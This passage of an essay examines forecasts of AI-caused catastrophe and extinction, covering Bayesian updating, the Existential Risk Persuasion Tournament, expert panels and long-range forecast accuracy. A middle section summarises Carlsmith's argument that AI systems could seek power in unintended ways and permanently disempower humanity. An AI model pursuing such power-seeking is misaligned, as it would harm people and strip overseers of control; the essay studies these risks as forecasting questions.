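The concerned group's median was 25% whatever the panel decided, which implies a likelihood ratio of 1. Suppose a concerned participant is already 95% sure that the technology will exist, so their second factor is about 26%. Complete certainty would raise their estimate by little more than one percentage point, and adopting the panel's 90% would lower it to just under 24%. This person would mostly learn from a "yes" that superforecasters had come to accept something the concerned group already believed.

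### Nobody can expect to be persuaded

Under the rule called conservation of expected evidence, a consistent person's present estimate is the average of the estimates they expect to hold later. Anyone who would raise their estimate if the answer is "yes" must therefore lower it if the answer is "no".

It is also why a sceptic who puts the risk at 0.1% can allow at most a 10% chance that they will one day put it at 1% or above, since 10% × 1% already makes up the whole 0.1%. The chance can be as high as 10% only if their estimate would fall to exactly zero in every other case. If it would otherwise end up at 0.05%, the limit is about 5%.

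A sceptic can still consistently make a very large change in response to a finding they thought unlikely. Kim's estimate would jump 250-fold, from 0.02% to 5%, if METR found the dangerous abilities. This was consistent because Kim gave that finding only a 0.1% chance. If METR found nothing, Kim's estimate would need to fall only to about 0.015%. Gus started at 0.5% and gave the finding a 3.5% chance, so his estimate would have to fall to about 0.34%, roughly a third lower, if METR found nothing.

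Suppose that Laura gives the panel a 20% chance of reaching its verdict on lethal technology, as the median sceptic did, and that she would then adopt its 90%. To be consistent with her present 20% for the technology, the rule requires her to drop to 2.5% after a "no", and her estimate of extinction would fall from 0.1% to 0.0125%. It's hard to see why she should be so reassured because 20 people in 2030 weren't yet 90% sure of something that might happen by 2100.

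She can make her estimates consistent in several ways. If a "no" would leave her at 15% for the technology, she can give the verdict a chance of only about 7%. If she thinks the verdict is 20% likely, she can respond to it less or raise her present estimate for the technology. And if the panel's reasons would move her to 1.8% for extinction, she can't consistently give more than a 5.6% chance to being moved that far while her present estimate is 0.1%.

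This is partly why the sceptics' reported movements look so small. A sceptic who puts the risk at 0.1% and gives the verdict a 20% chance cannot go above 0.5% on hearing it. If such a verdict ought to take any reasonable person to 10%, as a critic might say, and it is 20% likely, then the sceptic should already be at 2% or more. The critic therefore disagrees with the sceptic's present estimate, and can argue against it before the panel reports.

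The sceptic who multiplied their forecast by ten during the study was following this reasoning. A tenfold rise would be exactly right if they had thought their forecast equally likely to rise nineteenfold within seven years or to stay the same. They would then have to lower it to its original level if the seven years passed without incident.

None of this shows that an estimate is accurate, because a sceptic with an estimate of one in a million and a concerned participant with an estimate of 65% can both follow the rule perfectly.

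### The verdict as a cause and as a sign

The question "How high would the risk be if the panel gave its verdict?" can be read causally or evidentially. The causal reading is about how much the verdict itself would change the risk, with everything else held the same. Bayes' rule applies to the evidential reading, which is about how high someone should think the risk is on learning of the verdict, given everything it suggests about the world.

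An event can reduce a risk and also be evidence that the risk is higher than a forecaster thought. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of new AI regulations, which might make people safer but might also be a sign that AI had become alarming enough for a government to act. A forecaster who heard about the regulations could therefore become more worried without thinking them harmful.

Publishing a forecast doesn't create a weapon, but it might prompt governments to prepare or give somebody the idea of building one. James thought a warning could partly defeat itself. His own estimate was low partly because AI safety researchers were so worried, and he suspected theirs might be high partly because people like him weren't. On that view, the panel's forecast could reduce the danger and still be bad news. The sceptics' 0.75% and 0.19% don't imply that anyone would be safer if the panel kept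 quiet.

People can draw different conclusions from the same verdict, depending on how they explain it. For example, the study asked about a year of more than 15% global economic growth by 2070. If this happened, ten of the 22 participants would become more worried about AI, eight would become less worried, and four wouldn't change their views.

Vincent would raise his probability of catastrophe from 30% to 60%, because such growth would suggest that very powerful AI had arrived. Stella would lower hers from 10% to 1%. The question excluded anything produced by AI outside human control, so to her the growth would show that people had learned to control powerful systems. The growth would therefore multiply Vincent's odds of catastrophe by 3.5 and divide Stella's by 11. Both updates are consistent, because Vincent and Stella disagree about which kind of world would produce that much growth.

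Laura's reaction to the verdict will likewise depend on what she thinks led to it, and by 2030 she may already know. Suppose the panel based its verdict on a published laboratory result, and that the result and the verdict together have a likelihood ratio of 2.5. If reading about the result had already led Laura to double her odds of catastrophe, she should multiply them by only another 1.25 after the verdict. Multiplying by the full 2.5 would count the laboratory result twice.

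## What have superforecasters and experts forecast so far?

Nobody has yet published the forecast that the sceptics named, in which the leading superforecasters give a 90% chance that a technology capable of causing extinction will exist by 2100. FRI's question won't resolve until 2030. Superforecasters and domain experts have estimated the chance of extinction itself, though, and in one survey they estimated it again assuming that advanced AI had arrived.

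### The 2022 tournament

The most detailed of these forecasts come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which FRI ran from June to October 2022. The results appeared in a 2023 FRI report and later in the *International Journal of Forecasting* as *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025).

The tournament had 169 participants, probably 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, though accounts differ. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with FRI, gives these two numbers the other way round, but the tables in the same write-up contain answers from 88 superforecasters. Only about 30 of the experts specialised in AI, and about ten in nuclear risk.

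The tournament had four stages. Participants first made forecasts alone, then joined teams made up of either superforecasters or experts. In the third stage, FRI merged each superforecaster team with an expert team, and in the fourth, the teams looked at each other's forecasts. Participants could revise their forecasts at every stage, and FRI asked them to write down their reasons. It paid bonuses to people who wrote persuasive explanations and predicted other participants' forecasts well.

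After four months of discussion, neither the experts nor the superforecasters had changed the other group's views much, and their median forecasts for 2100 were still far apart. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, the hope had been that the experts' knowledge and the superforecasters' skill would together produce good predictions that both groups could accept.

| By 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
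|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 12% | 2.13% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |

A "catastrophe" here means more than 10% of humanity dying within five years, and "extinction" includes any fall in the population to below 5,000. The experts' figures for AI come only from the AI specialists.

These medians suggest that the two groups disagree much more about whether AI will kill a tenth of humanity than about whether such a catastrophe would go on to kill nearly everyone. Dividing the median chance of AI-caused extinction by the median chance of an AI-caused catastrophe gives about 25% for the experts and 18% for the superforecasters.

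The same calculation gives much lower ratios for other dangers. The superforecasters gave nuclear weapons a 4% chance of causing a catastrophe and a 0.074% chance of causing extinction, a ratio of about 2%. For engineered pathogens the figures were 0.8% and 0.01%, or about 1%. (FRI asked about engineered pathogens only in a survey after the tournament, because its funders worried about spreading dangerous information.) Ratios of medians are rough, but the superforecasters seem to have thought survivors much less likely after an AI catastrophe than after a nuclear war or a plague. These numbers only partly support the view that AI risk is tiny because some people always survive disasters.

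The superforecasters also expected most of the risk to come after 2050. They put the chance of AI-caused extinction at 0.0001% (one in a million) by 2030 and 0.03% by 2050, which is less than a tenth of their 0.38% for the century. The experts gave 1.1% by 2050, over a third of their total for the century.

The two groups agreed on the risk of extinction from natural causes such as asteroids, which both put at about 0.004%. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that this counts against the idea that experts exaggerate every risk. But natural disasters, unlike AI, have a long record from which forecasters can work out a base rate.

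The groups disagreed less about what AI would be able to do than about its consequences. The experts' median date for "advanced AI", which FRI defined by a long list of abilities, was 2046, and the superforecasters' was 2060. But the AI experts saw a 25% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2100, while the superforecasters saw only a 2% to 3% chance. Many superforecasters evidently expected that very capable machines would not transform society.

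Karger and colleagues suspect that so few people changed their minds because participants looked for evidence that confirmed what they already thought, especially on questions so long-term that they would never be confronted with the right answer. Some participants who commented on *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* blamed the format. One had spent about 90 minutes on a single initial forecast and often waited more than a week for replies, by which time they had forgotten most of their own reasoning. Others would have preferred calls to comment threads. FRI arranged calls in its 2023 study, but the sceptics and the concerned hardly converged there either.

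### Scoring a forecast for 2100

Forecasting tournaments normally reward people for accuracy. This is difficult for questions about extinction by 2100, because the outcome would be known too late to reward the forecasters, and no one would be alive to receive a reward if humanity went extinct. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) described ordinary tournaments as "misaligned" with the goal of producing useful forecasts in this field, partly because feedback on accuracy is so slow.

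For dates after 2030, the XPT used reciprocal scoring instead. Each participant gave their own forecast and also predicted what the superforecasters and the experts would forecast. FRI gave the highest scores to the people whose predictions came closest to the two groups' actual forecasts.

Suppose Nora puts the chance of AI-caused extinction at 10%, but predicts a median of 0.4% for the superforecasters and 3% for the experts. She gets an excellent score because her predictions nearly match the real medians, and her own 10% estimate doesn't affect the score.

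The method relies on the idea that good judges of a question will tend to reach similar answers. If a participant expects the others to be careful and well informed, she can predict their answers partly by working out the right answer herself. If they are doing the same, everyone has a reason to look for the truth, because that is the answer they are most likely to agree on. But the method can't correct a mistake that everybody shares. If the whole group underestimates a danger, the participant who best predicts that underestimate gets the best score.

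There is some evidence that people who do well at reciprocal scoring are also more accurate on short-range questions, but nobody knows whether this holds for long-range ones. In the XPT, people with high reciprocal scores gave lower estimates of risk. The best-scoring fifth of superforecasters gave a median probability of 0.088% for AI-caused extinction by 2100, about a quarter of the figure for all superforecasters. The best-scoring fifth of AI experts gave a median of 0.24%, compared with 3% for all AI experts.

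This gives sceptics only thin evidence that the better judges are less afraid, because only five AI experts were in the top fifth. Hadshar also points out that the superforecasters did better than the experts only because they were better at predicting *other superforecasters*. The two groups were about equally good at predicting experts. Superforecasters are a fairly small community and have spent years discussing forecasts with each other, so they may simply know how other superforecasters think.

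Karger and colleagues found that the people most worried about AI overestimated how worried everyone else was. That might be poor judgement, but people of all opinions tend to assume that others agree with them, and a superforecaster who did so would still have predicted the superforecasters' median quite well. Accuracy on the tournament's short-range questions doesn't settle who is right about the long-range ones either. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports no correlation so far between short-range accuracy and long-range forecasts.

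### What if advanced AI arrives?

After the tournament, FRI asked participants to suppose that artificial general intelligence (AGI) had arisen by 2070. It defined AGI as cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labour, or that transforms the world to a comparable degree. The answers are the closest available evidence of how superforecasters would respond to the arrival of a potentially lethal technology, although such an AI wouldn't necessarily be able to kill everyone.

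| Median chance of extinction | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Caused by AI, by 2100 | 0.225% | 2% |
| By 2100, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 1% | 6% |
| By 2200, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 3% | 7% |

(The first row is lower than the tournament's main results because it includes only people who answered the later survey, 78 superforecasters and just over 20 AI experts.)

The superforecasters' estimate of the risk of extinction by 2100 more than quadruples, from 0.225% to 1%, if AGI arrives by 2070. They gave AGI a 13% chance of arriving by then, according to *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*. Someone who held all three of these medians would have to put the risk at about 0.11% if AGI did not arrive by 2070, and would therefore think extinction about nine times as likely if it did.

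This makes the typical XPT superforecaster look more like Laura, who doubted that the technology would come, than like Martin, who expected it and trusted humanity to survive. But the resemblance is only partial, because even supposing that AGI arrives, the superforecasters gave humanity a 99% chance of surviving until 2100. The remaining 1% is close to the 0.75% that the sceptics in the 2023 study expected to give if a panel confidently predicted a lethal technology.

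The fourfold rise may not be real, however. Participants in the tournament estimated the risk of extinction *caused by AI*, whereas the later survey question was about "the probability of human extinction" if AGI arrived, with no further details. In the main tournament, the superforecasters had put the risk of extinction from *any* cause at 1%, and the experts, across all fields, had put it at 6%. These are the same figures that the two groups later gave for extinction if AGI arrived. If they read the later question literally, AGI might have added little or nothing to their estimates of the total risk. They may well have taken the question to be about AI, since it came after months of discussing AI risk, but we can't tell from the survey how they read it.

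The forecasts also depend heavily on how the technology is defined. The superforecasters thought there was a 50% chance of "advanced AI" by 2060, but only a 13% chance of AGI by 2070. They gave a 3.75% chance of "transformative AI" by 2070, which FRI defined as a year of more than 15% growth in the world economy. The term "extinction-capable technology" is at least as open to interpretation as any of these.

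### A second panel looks at the argument step by step

In 2023 the forecasting company Good Judgment asked a different group of superforecasters to review a report by Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the review. The report was about the risk that AI systems would seek power in ways their makers didn't intend and end up taking control from humanity. Carlsmith had split the argument into six premises and given each a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true. The superforecasters gave their own probabilities for the same premises.

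| Premise, by 2070 | Carlsmith | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| People can build AI that is highly capable, makes plans and understands its strategic position, at an affordable cost | 65% | 80% |
| They have strong incentives to build and use it | 80% | 90% |
| Building a version that won't seek power in unintended ways is much harder than building one that will but looks attractive anyway | 40% | 58% |
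| Some systems in use seek power in ways that do enormous damage, for example more than $1 trillion | 65% | 25% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5% |
| That loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| All six are true | 5% | 1% |

The first three premises are that people will be able to build dangerous AI, will want to build it, and will find it hard to make safe. The superforecasters thought each premise was *more* likely than Carlsmith did. The product of the three probabilities is 42% for the superforecasters and 21% for Carlsmith.

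Almost all of the superforecasters' doubt was about the last three. Carlsmith's figures for these multiply to 25%, and the superforecasters' to only 0.5%. (That would make their overall estimate about 0.2%, not the 1% they reported, presumably because the typical answer to each premise came from different people. Working back from the 1% gives about 2.4% for the last three premises, which is still only a tenth of Carlsmith's figure.)

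This second group was much more like Martin. They already thought it fairly likely that people would have both the means and the motive to build AI that was hard to control, so telling them that the technology was coming would have done little to change their views. But they didn't accept that such AI would do a trillion dollars of damage, that the damage would grow until humans lost control for good, or that losing control would necessarily be an existential catastrophe.

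The second panel of superforecasters also put AGI by 2070 at 40%, about three times the XPT superforecasters' 13%. If AGI arrived by then, they saw a 6% chance of existential catastrophe from out-of-control AGI by 2200, twice what the XPT group had given for extinction. Existential catastrophe is a broader category than extinction, and the definitions of AGI may have differed. ChatGPT also came out between the end of the XPT and the second panel's answers. Even so, two groups of superforecasters gave quite different answers to similar questions less than a year apart, so whether superforecasters resemble Laura or Martin seems to depend on which group is asked and when.

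### The panels of 2025 and 2026

FRI now runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a three-year survey that puts new questions to AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public every few weeks or months. Its ninth round ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, and FRI's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the main results. They include forecasts of an AI catastrophe, with the same 10% threshold as in the XPT, but not of extinction or of whether an extinction-capable technology will exist.

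The median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 5%. FRI also asked for estimates under two scenarios for AI in 2030. In the "slow" scenario, AI is only a capable assistant to human workers, and in the "rapid" one it matches or beats the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

| Experts' median chance of an AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
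| No assumption about progress | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Experts' answers also indicate how much the arrival of a powerful technology would change people's forecasts. Experts who learned that AI would surpass humans by 2030 would double their estimate of the risk this century, from 5% to 10%. If they learned that progress would be slow, they would more than halve it. They explained that rapid progress leaves governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would come first and frighten governments into acting, which is what many of the sceptics in the 2023 study expected.

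LEAP's median expert gave a 62% chance that, by 2050, an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. The median superforecaster gave 70%, and the public 35%. Superforecasters can be more pessimistic than experts about a serious accident and still be much more optimistic about human survival. Experts and superforecasters both saw an even chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the first release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two of Anthropic's models, but this didn't count as restricting a first release because the models were already out.

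*Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), from the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), introduced a dashboard that combines the forecasts of four leading AI models. In September 2026 their median forecast was a 6% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100, more than double the experts' figures. Catastrophe here still means the death of a tenth of humanity, not extinction. The models' estimates also varied, from 1.5% to 7.5% for 2050. A sceptic who defers to whoever has the best forecasting record may soon have to decide how much weight to give these forecasts, because in July 2026 an AI model matched superforecasters on FRI's own benchmark.

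Metaculus, a website where anyone can make forecasts, has a question about extinction or near-extinction from any cause. A revised version of *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reports that the average forecast was 5% by 2100 as of March 2026. That is five times the XPT superforecasters' median, but it is a mean, so a few very high forecasts can raise it a lot.

Surveys of opinion on policy are even harder to compare. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. Someone could hold that view whether they put the chance of catastrophe at 30% or at 1%, so the result is little evidence of how likely the researchers think extinction is. In the XPT, for example, the superforecasters put the chance of extinction caused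 by AI below 1%, but still gave AI the largest share when FRI asked how they would divide an extra $10,000 among the different risks.

### Disagreement behind the medians

A median can hide how much a group disagrees. In the discussion of *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, one of the tournament's researchers explained that the XPT superforecasters' first estimates of the chance that AI would cause extinction by 2030 ranged from 0% to 21.9%. The median was around one in a million. An answer of exactly zero is strange from a skilled forecaster, because it means that no evidence could change their mind, though some people may have rounded down.

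Individual forecasters are also unsure of their own answers. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that roughly half of the variation in experts' forecasts across all of LEAP's early questions came from experts disagreeing with each other, and the rest from the uncertainty each expert expressed.

The verdict that the sceptics named would also be a median. FRI's test could be met if 11 of the 20 superforecasters gave the technology at least a 95% chance, even if the other nine thought it unlikely, because the tenth-highest and eleventh-highest answers, which determine the median, would both be above 90%. A sceptic would probably want to know whether the panel had agreed or had only just passed the threshold.

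Other forecasters with good records have given much higher estimates of the risk from AI. Thirteen members of Samotsvety, a group that has done well in forecasting competitions, put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 at 25%, assuming that no other catastrophe came first. The XPT superforecasters put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 2.13%. The questions differ, since an AI could take over without killing a tenth of humanity, but this is unlikely to explain the whole gap. A sceptic who wants to defer to accurate forecasters therefore has to choose between the groups. The XPT had more forecasters and paid them for their reciprocal scores, while Samotsvety's members may have known more about AI and thought about it for longer.

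### Anchoring

People who are unsure of a number tend to stay close to one they have just seen, which psychologists call anchoring. FRI found an example when it surveyed the public about the chance of extinction. The median estimate was about 5% when people answered in percentages, but about 1 in 15 million, several hundred thousand times lower, when they answered in odds.

The two versions of the survey also gave people different examples of probabilities, so the examples may have affected the answers as much as the format did. Either way, many people had no stable number in mind. A person who thinks extinction is possible but very unlikely might write "1%" on one form and "1 in a million" on another and mean much the same thing by both.

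One FRI employee, commenting in a personal capacity, thought the question format would have affected the tournament's participants much less than the public. Many of the experts already had a view, and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. That is plausible, but FRI didn't run the same experiment on the participants. Even a far smaller effect would matter here, because if changing the format moved a sceptic's answer by a factor of ten, it would move it further than the verdict on lethal technology would.

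The XPT also gave its participants earlier estimates of AI risk to read. Four of the seven were 5%, and the others included 10% and 0.05%. The AI experts' median for AI-caused extinction was 3%, and critics have suggested that the experts were reluctant to stray far from 5%. But the superforecasters could read the same list and still ended up at 0.38%, so anchoring can't explain the whole gap unless it affected the experts much more strongly. It might also have raised the superforecasters' estimates, if some of them would otherwise have given one in a million.

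### Who becomes an expert, and who answers

Experts on existential risk may be worried because of what they have learned, or they may have entered the field because they were already worried. The effective altruism movement treats existential risk as one of the world's most important problems, and about 42% of the experts in the XPT had attended one of its meetups, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Someone who thinks that AI poses no serious danger is unlikely to spend a career studying how it could cause human extinction, so the experts' views partly reflect who chose to enter the field.

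Dropout narrowed the sample further. The tournament demanded a lot of time, and 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. One commenter suggested that the experts who stayed were unusually open to strange ideas, including the idea that humanity might soon go extinct. Nobody has tested this, but the experts who left probably had at least slightly different views from those who finished.

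The LEAP results fit the suspicion that the XPT's experts were unusually worried. In 2026, LEAP's median expert gave a 5% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100, whereas AI experts in the XPT gave 12% in 2022. These were different people answering differently worded questions, so the gap doesn't show that experts have become less worried. It does suggest that AI experts' forecasts can differ by a factor of two or more depending on which experts FRI recruits.

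Selection can also make a group look too relaxed. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed AI experts and found that many knew little about the main ideas in AI safety, despite being highly skilled in machine learning. Those who knew the least were also the least worried. This may be because the arguments are good and people become concerned once they understand them, or because people who find the arguments silly never bother to learn them. Both explanations could be true, and a single survey can't separate them.

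The superforecasters' judgement about lethal technology would be less exposed to this problem, because superforecasters aren't selected for worrying about extinction. Agreement among domain experts is harder to interpret. If the experts who agreed had expected such a technology all along, a sceptic would learn very little from their agreement. Agreement from AI researchers or biologists who used to think it impossible would be much more informative, and a survey could look for such changes of mind by asking the same experts more than once.

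## How accurate are these forecasters on questions like this?

Superforecasters earned their reputation mostly on questions that resolve within months. Two typical questions from a Metaculus tournament in spring 2026 were how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter and whether OpenAI would file for a stock-market listing before mid-March. A forecaster can answer hundreds of questions like these and soon have a meaningful accuracy score. But Tetlock identified the first superforecasters in the early 2010s, so it is too early to score any of them on a 25-year forecast, let alone a 70-year forecast, as the panel's on lethal technology would be.

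Older predictions by other people help only a little. Open Philanthropy points out that past long-range forecasts were often too imprecise to mark as right or wrong. Even a precise forecast can be hard to check decades later, because people may have stopped collecting reliable figures.

### Forecasts made 25 years ahead

One small study did score forecasts over such a long period. Tetlock asked 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997 how likely it was that each of about twenty countries would declare itself a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 he also asked about secessions, changes to national borders and nuclear war. The last 25-year forecasts came due in 2022, and Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored them in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (2024). None of the participants were superforecasters. Some specialised in the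 subject of the question, and the rest were well-educated generalists.

The accuracy scores are Brier scores. A Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect score is 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

| Average Brier score (lower is better) | Specialists | Generalists |
|---|---|---|
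| Which countries would declare nuclear weapons | 0.034 | 0.057 |
| Which borders would change | 0.097 | 0.092 |
| Nuclear war within 10 and 25 years | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| The same forecasts, if a nuclear war had broken out in 1997–2007 | 0.85 | 0.73 |

The specialists in nuclear proliferation clearly beat the generalists, and they didn't do it by predicting proliferation everywhere. When they thought a country more likely than not to declare nuclear weapons, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for the generalists. Their advantage also grew as the forecasts looked further into the future. *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, a follow-up article, measures how well each group told the countries apart. If you picked one country that went nuclear within 25 years and one that didn't, the specialists would have rated the first as more likely to do so about 97% of the time, and the generalists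 about 89%. But specialists in border disputes did no better than anyone else.

Some questions can be forecast 25 years ahead, and knowing the subject improved accuracy on the question closest to weapons technology. Participants made these forecasts at a rate of about one country a minute. Averaging their forecasts improved accuracy most over the longest period, which is encouraging for a panel that reports a median.

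The questions were fairly easy, though, because Tetlock and his co-authors deliberately chose things that change slowly. They admit to "posing easy questions in a placid period of history". By 1988 the nuclear bomb had existed for over forty years and the countries that might build one were already under suspicion, whereas nobody can list the likely builders of a technology that hasn't been invented.

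People also tend to underestimate how much risk accumulates over long periods. A constant risk of 1% a year comes to 63% over a century. Tetlock and colleagues looked at forecasts that gave an event at least a 10% chance within five years, and found that most of the matching forecasts for 10 and 25 years were lower than a constant risk would imply. The XPT superforecasters don't seem to have made the same mistake about AI. At a constant rate, their one-in-a-million chance of extinction by 2030 would grow to about one in 100,000 by 2100. They gave 0.38%, nearly 400 times as much, so they must have expected the danger to increase.

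### Events that have never happened

The forecasts of nuclear war are the closest in the study to a forecast of extinction. In 1997, the proliferation specialists put the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within 25 years at 11%, and the generalists put it at 18%. No one did, so the specialists got the better score. The table shows that they would have got the worse score if nuclear war had broken out in the first ten years. Tetlock and colleagues conclude more generally that an unexpected cataclysm will discredit the best forecasters whenever they were more dismissive of it than other people.

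Karger guessed that sceptics and the concerned would also disagree about the Cold War, and there is some support for this. The forecasters who thought the superpowers had come close to nuclear war also gave higher odds of one in future. They scored worse too, but only because no war happened. If the true risk had been 18%, a forecaster who said 18% would still have scored worse than one who said 11% unless war broke out, so the less accurate forecast would have scored better 82% of the time.

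Extinction is a more extreme case, because forecasts of it can only be scored if humanity survives, and each year of survival favours whoever gave the lowest probability. By 2031, superforecasters will almost certainly have a better score than AI experts on extinction by 2030, but that will be very weak evidence about which group was right.

Ordinary scores hardly measure skill with tiny probabilities. If an event has a one-in-a-million chance and a forecaster says 1%, the mistake adds an average of only 0.0001 to their Brier score. Saying one in a million when the real chance is 1% adds the same amount. The gap between specialists' and generalists' scores on nuclear proliferation was 0.023, more than 200 times as large, so a small advantage on everyday questions would hide either mistake.

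Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. They calculate how many forecasts it would take to be 95% sure that the perfect forecaster would score better. It takes about a trillion with the Brier score and about a hundred million with the logarithmic score.

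The logarithmic score penalises underestimating a risk more heavily than overestimating it, which is why Tetlock and colleagues recommend it for catastrophes. In the example above, forecasting one in a million when the truth is 1% adds about eight times as much to the expected penalty as forecasting 1% when the truth is one in a million. But the score can't test forecasts of catastrophes unless some catastrophes occur, and a good record on elections can't show whether the superforecasters' 0.38% should have been 0.04% or 4%.

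### How the XPT's early questions turned out

The XPT's short-range questions allow a fairer comparison between superforecasters and domain experts. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved, and the Forecasting Research Institute scored them. Both groups had underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters had done so by more. Three of the four AI results below are scores on standard tests of mathematics (MATH), knowledge of many academic subjects (MMLU) and understanding of long texts (QuALITY). The fourth is the gold-medal performance that AI systems achieved in July 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students.

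| Probability given to what AI achieved | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

On each of the four questions, the experts gave the actual result two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. If the results had been independent, multiplying these ratios would make the whole set about 65 times as likely on the experts' forecasts. But the results all depended on the same general progress in language models, so anyone who misjudged that progress would have missed all four. The true ratio in the experts' favour is therefore much closer to the ratio for a single question than to 65.

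On climate technology, both groups instead overestimated progress, and the experts did so by more. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Superforecasters predicted that machines would capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year and experts predicted 0.60 million, but the machines captured 0.01 million.

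In both fields, the superforecasters expected slower change than the experts did. This made their forecasts more accurate on hydrogen but less accurate on AI, so their caution looks more like a general habit than a judgement about AI specifically. That habit may suit some routes to a lethal technology better than others. Hydrogen and carbon capture need expensive equipment and years of construction, while a language model can improve as fast as its developers can train a new one. A sceptic who relies on the superforecasters' caution is assuming that the lethal technology would also depend on a slow process, such as construction.

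The two groups were about equally accurate across all the resolved questions. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. Members of the public did far worse, at 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

Individual participants were no more accurate than two simple rules, that nothing would change and that the current trend would continue. Their median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. It may have done slightly better than the rule that nothing changes, but not the rule that the trend continues. This is a reason to take a panel's median more seriously than any one member's opinion. These results also show how much the forecasters' success depends on the world carrying on as before, and a technology able to kill everyone would be a break with the past.

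These results don't show whose long-range forecasts to trust, because the correlations between short-range accuracy and estimates of existential risk were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The next batch of questions, which resolve in 2030, may show more clearly which group is more accurate. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance, and the experts gave it 9%.

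### The 2023 cruxes in 2026

Some of the possible cruxes from FRI's 2023 study have already come true, or nearly. One was whether AI would solve a very famous mathematical problem by 2030. The qualifying problems were the Millennium Prize problems (seven problems, each with a million-dollar reward), the unsolved problems from David Hilbert's 1900 list, and the Collatz conjecture, a puzzle about sequences of whole numbers. In September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Millennium Prize problem on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow.

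The sceptics had given this a 20% chance and the concerned group only 10%. In this case at least, people who think AI is safe weren't the only ones who underrated its ability in mathematics.

The other crux was whether AI would forecast better than superforecasters by 2030. The sceptics gave this a 19% chance and the concerned group 33%. By the end of 2026, AI and professional forecasters were roughly tied. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that a team of ten professionals on Metaculus beat a team of the ten best AI systems by an average of 0.26 points a question, which was far from statistically significant. The professionals had won by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Four of the ten professionals still did better than every individual AI system.

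A comparison with Tetlock's superforecasters, a different group from the Metaculus professionals, gives a similar result. *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) describes a system from Cassi AI that ranks slightly above the median superforecaster on questions from prediction markets. Such questions often need judgement about one-off events, so they are harder to answer by looking up data. But the institute hadn't collected new superforecaster predictions since 2024, so it had to estimate how well superforecasters would have done. It planned a new round for autumn 2026.

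Language models have improved at forecasting faster than people in the field expected. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) recalls writing a year earlier that the best models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. De Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, now thinks the models are close to matching them.

The sceptics hadn't expected either event to change their estimates of existential risk. More generally, Rosenberg and colleagues found that progress in many AI capabilities wasn't a strong crux for either camp. A sceptic who has followed the news since 2023 can therefore consistently say that it gives them no reason to worry more.

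But the sceptics were asked how they would react if an AI solved the mathematical problem by 2030, and one solved it less than halfway through that period. Their answers had to cover a success in December 2030 as well as one in 2026. If someone's low estimate of the risk depends on AI developing slowly, an early success should raise that estimate more than a late one, so they may have good reason to react more strongly than they predicted.

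### Moving the dates

Specialist AI forecasters have also had to change their minds. The news site Nextgov/FCW reported in November 2026 that Sentinel, a group of forecasters that watches for global catastrophes, had moved its forecast date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028.

The AI Futures Project, a small research group, has published enough of its forecasts to show errors in both directions. It wrote *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent within about a year. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, estimated that measurable progress had been only about 65% as fast as in the scenario. (They later raised this to about 75%.)

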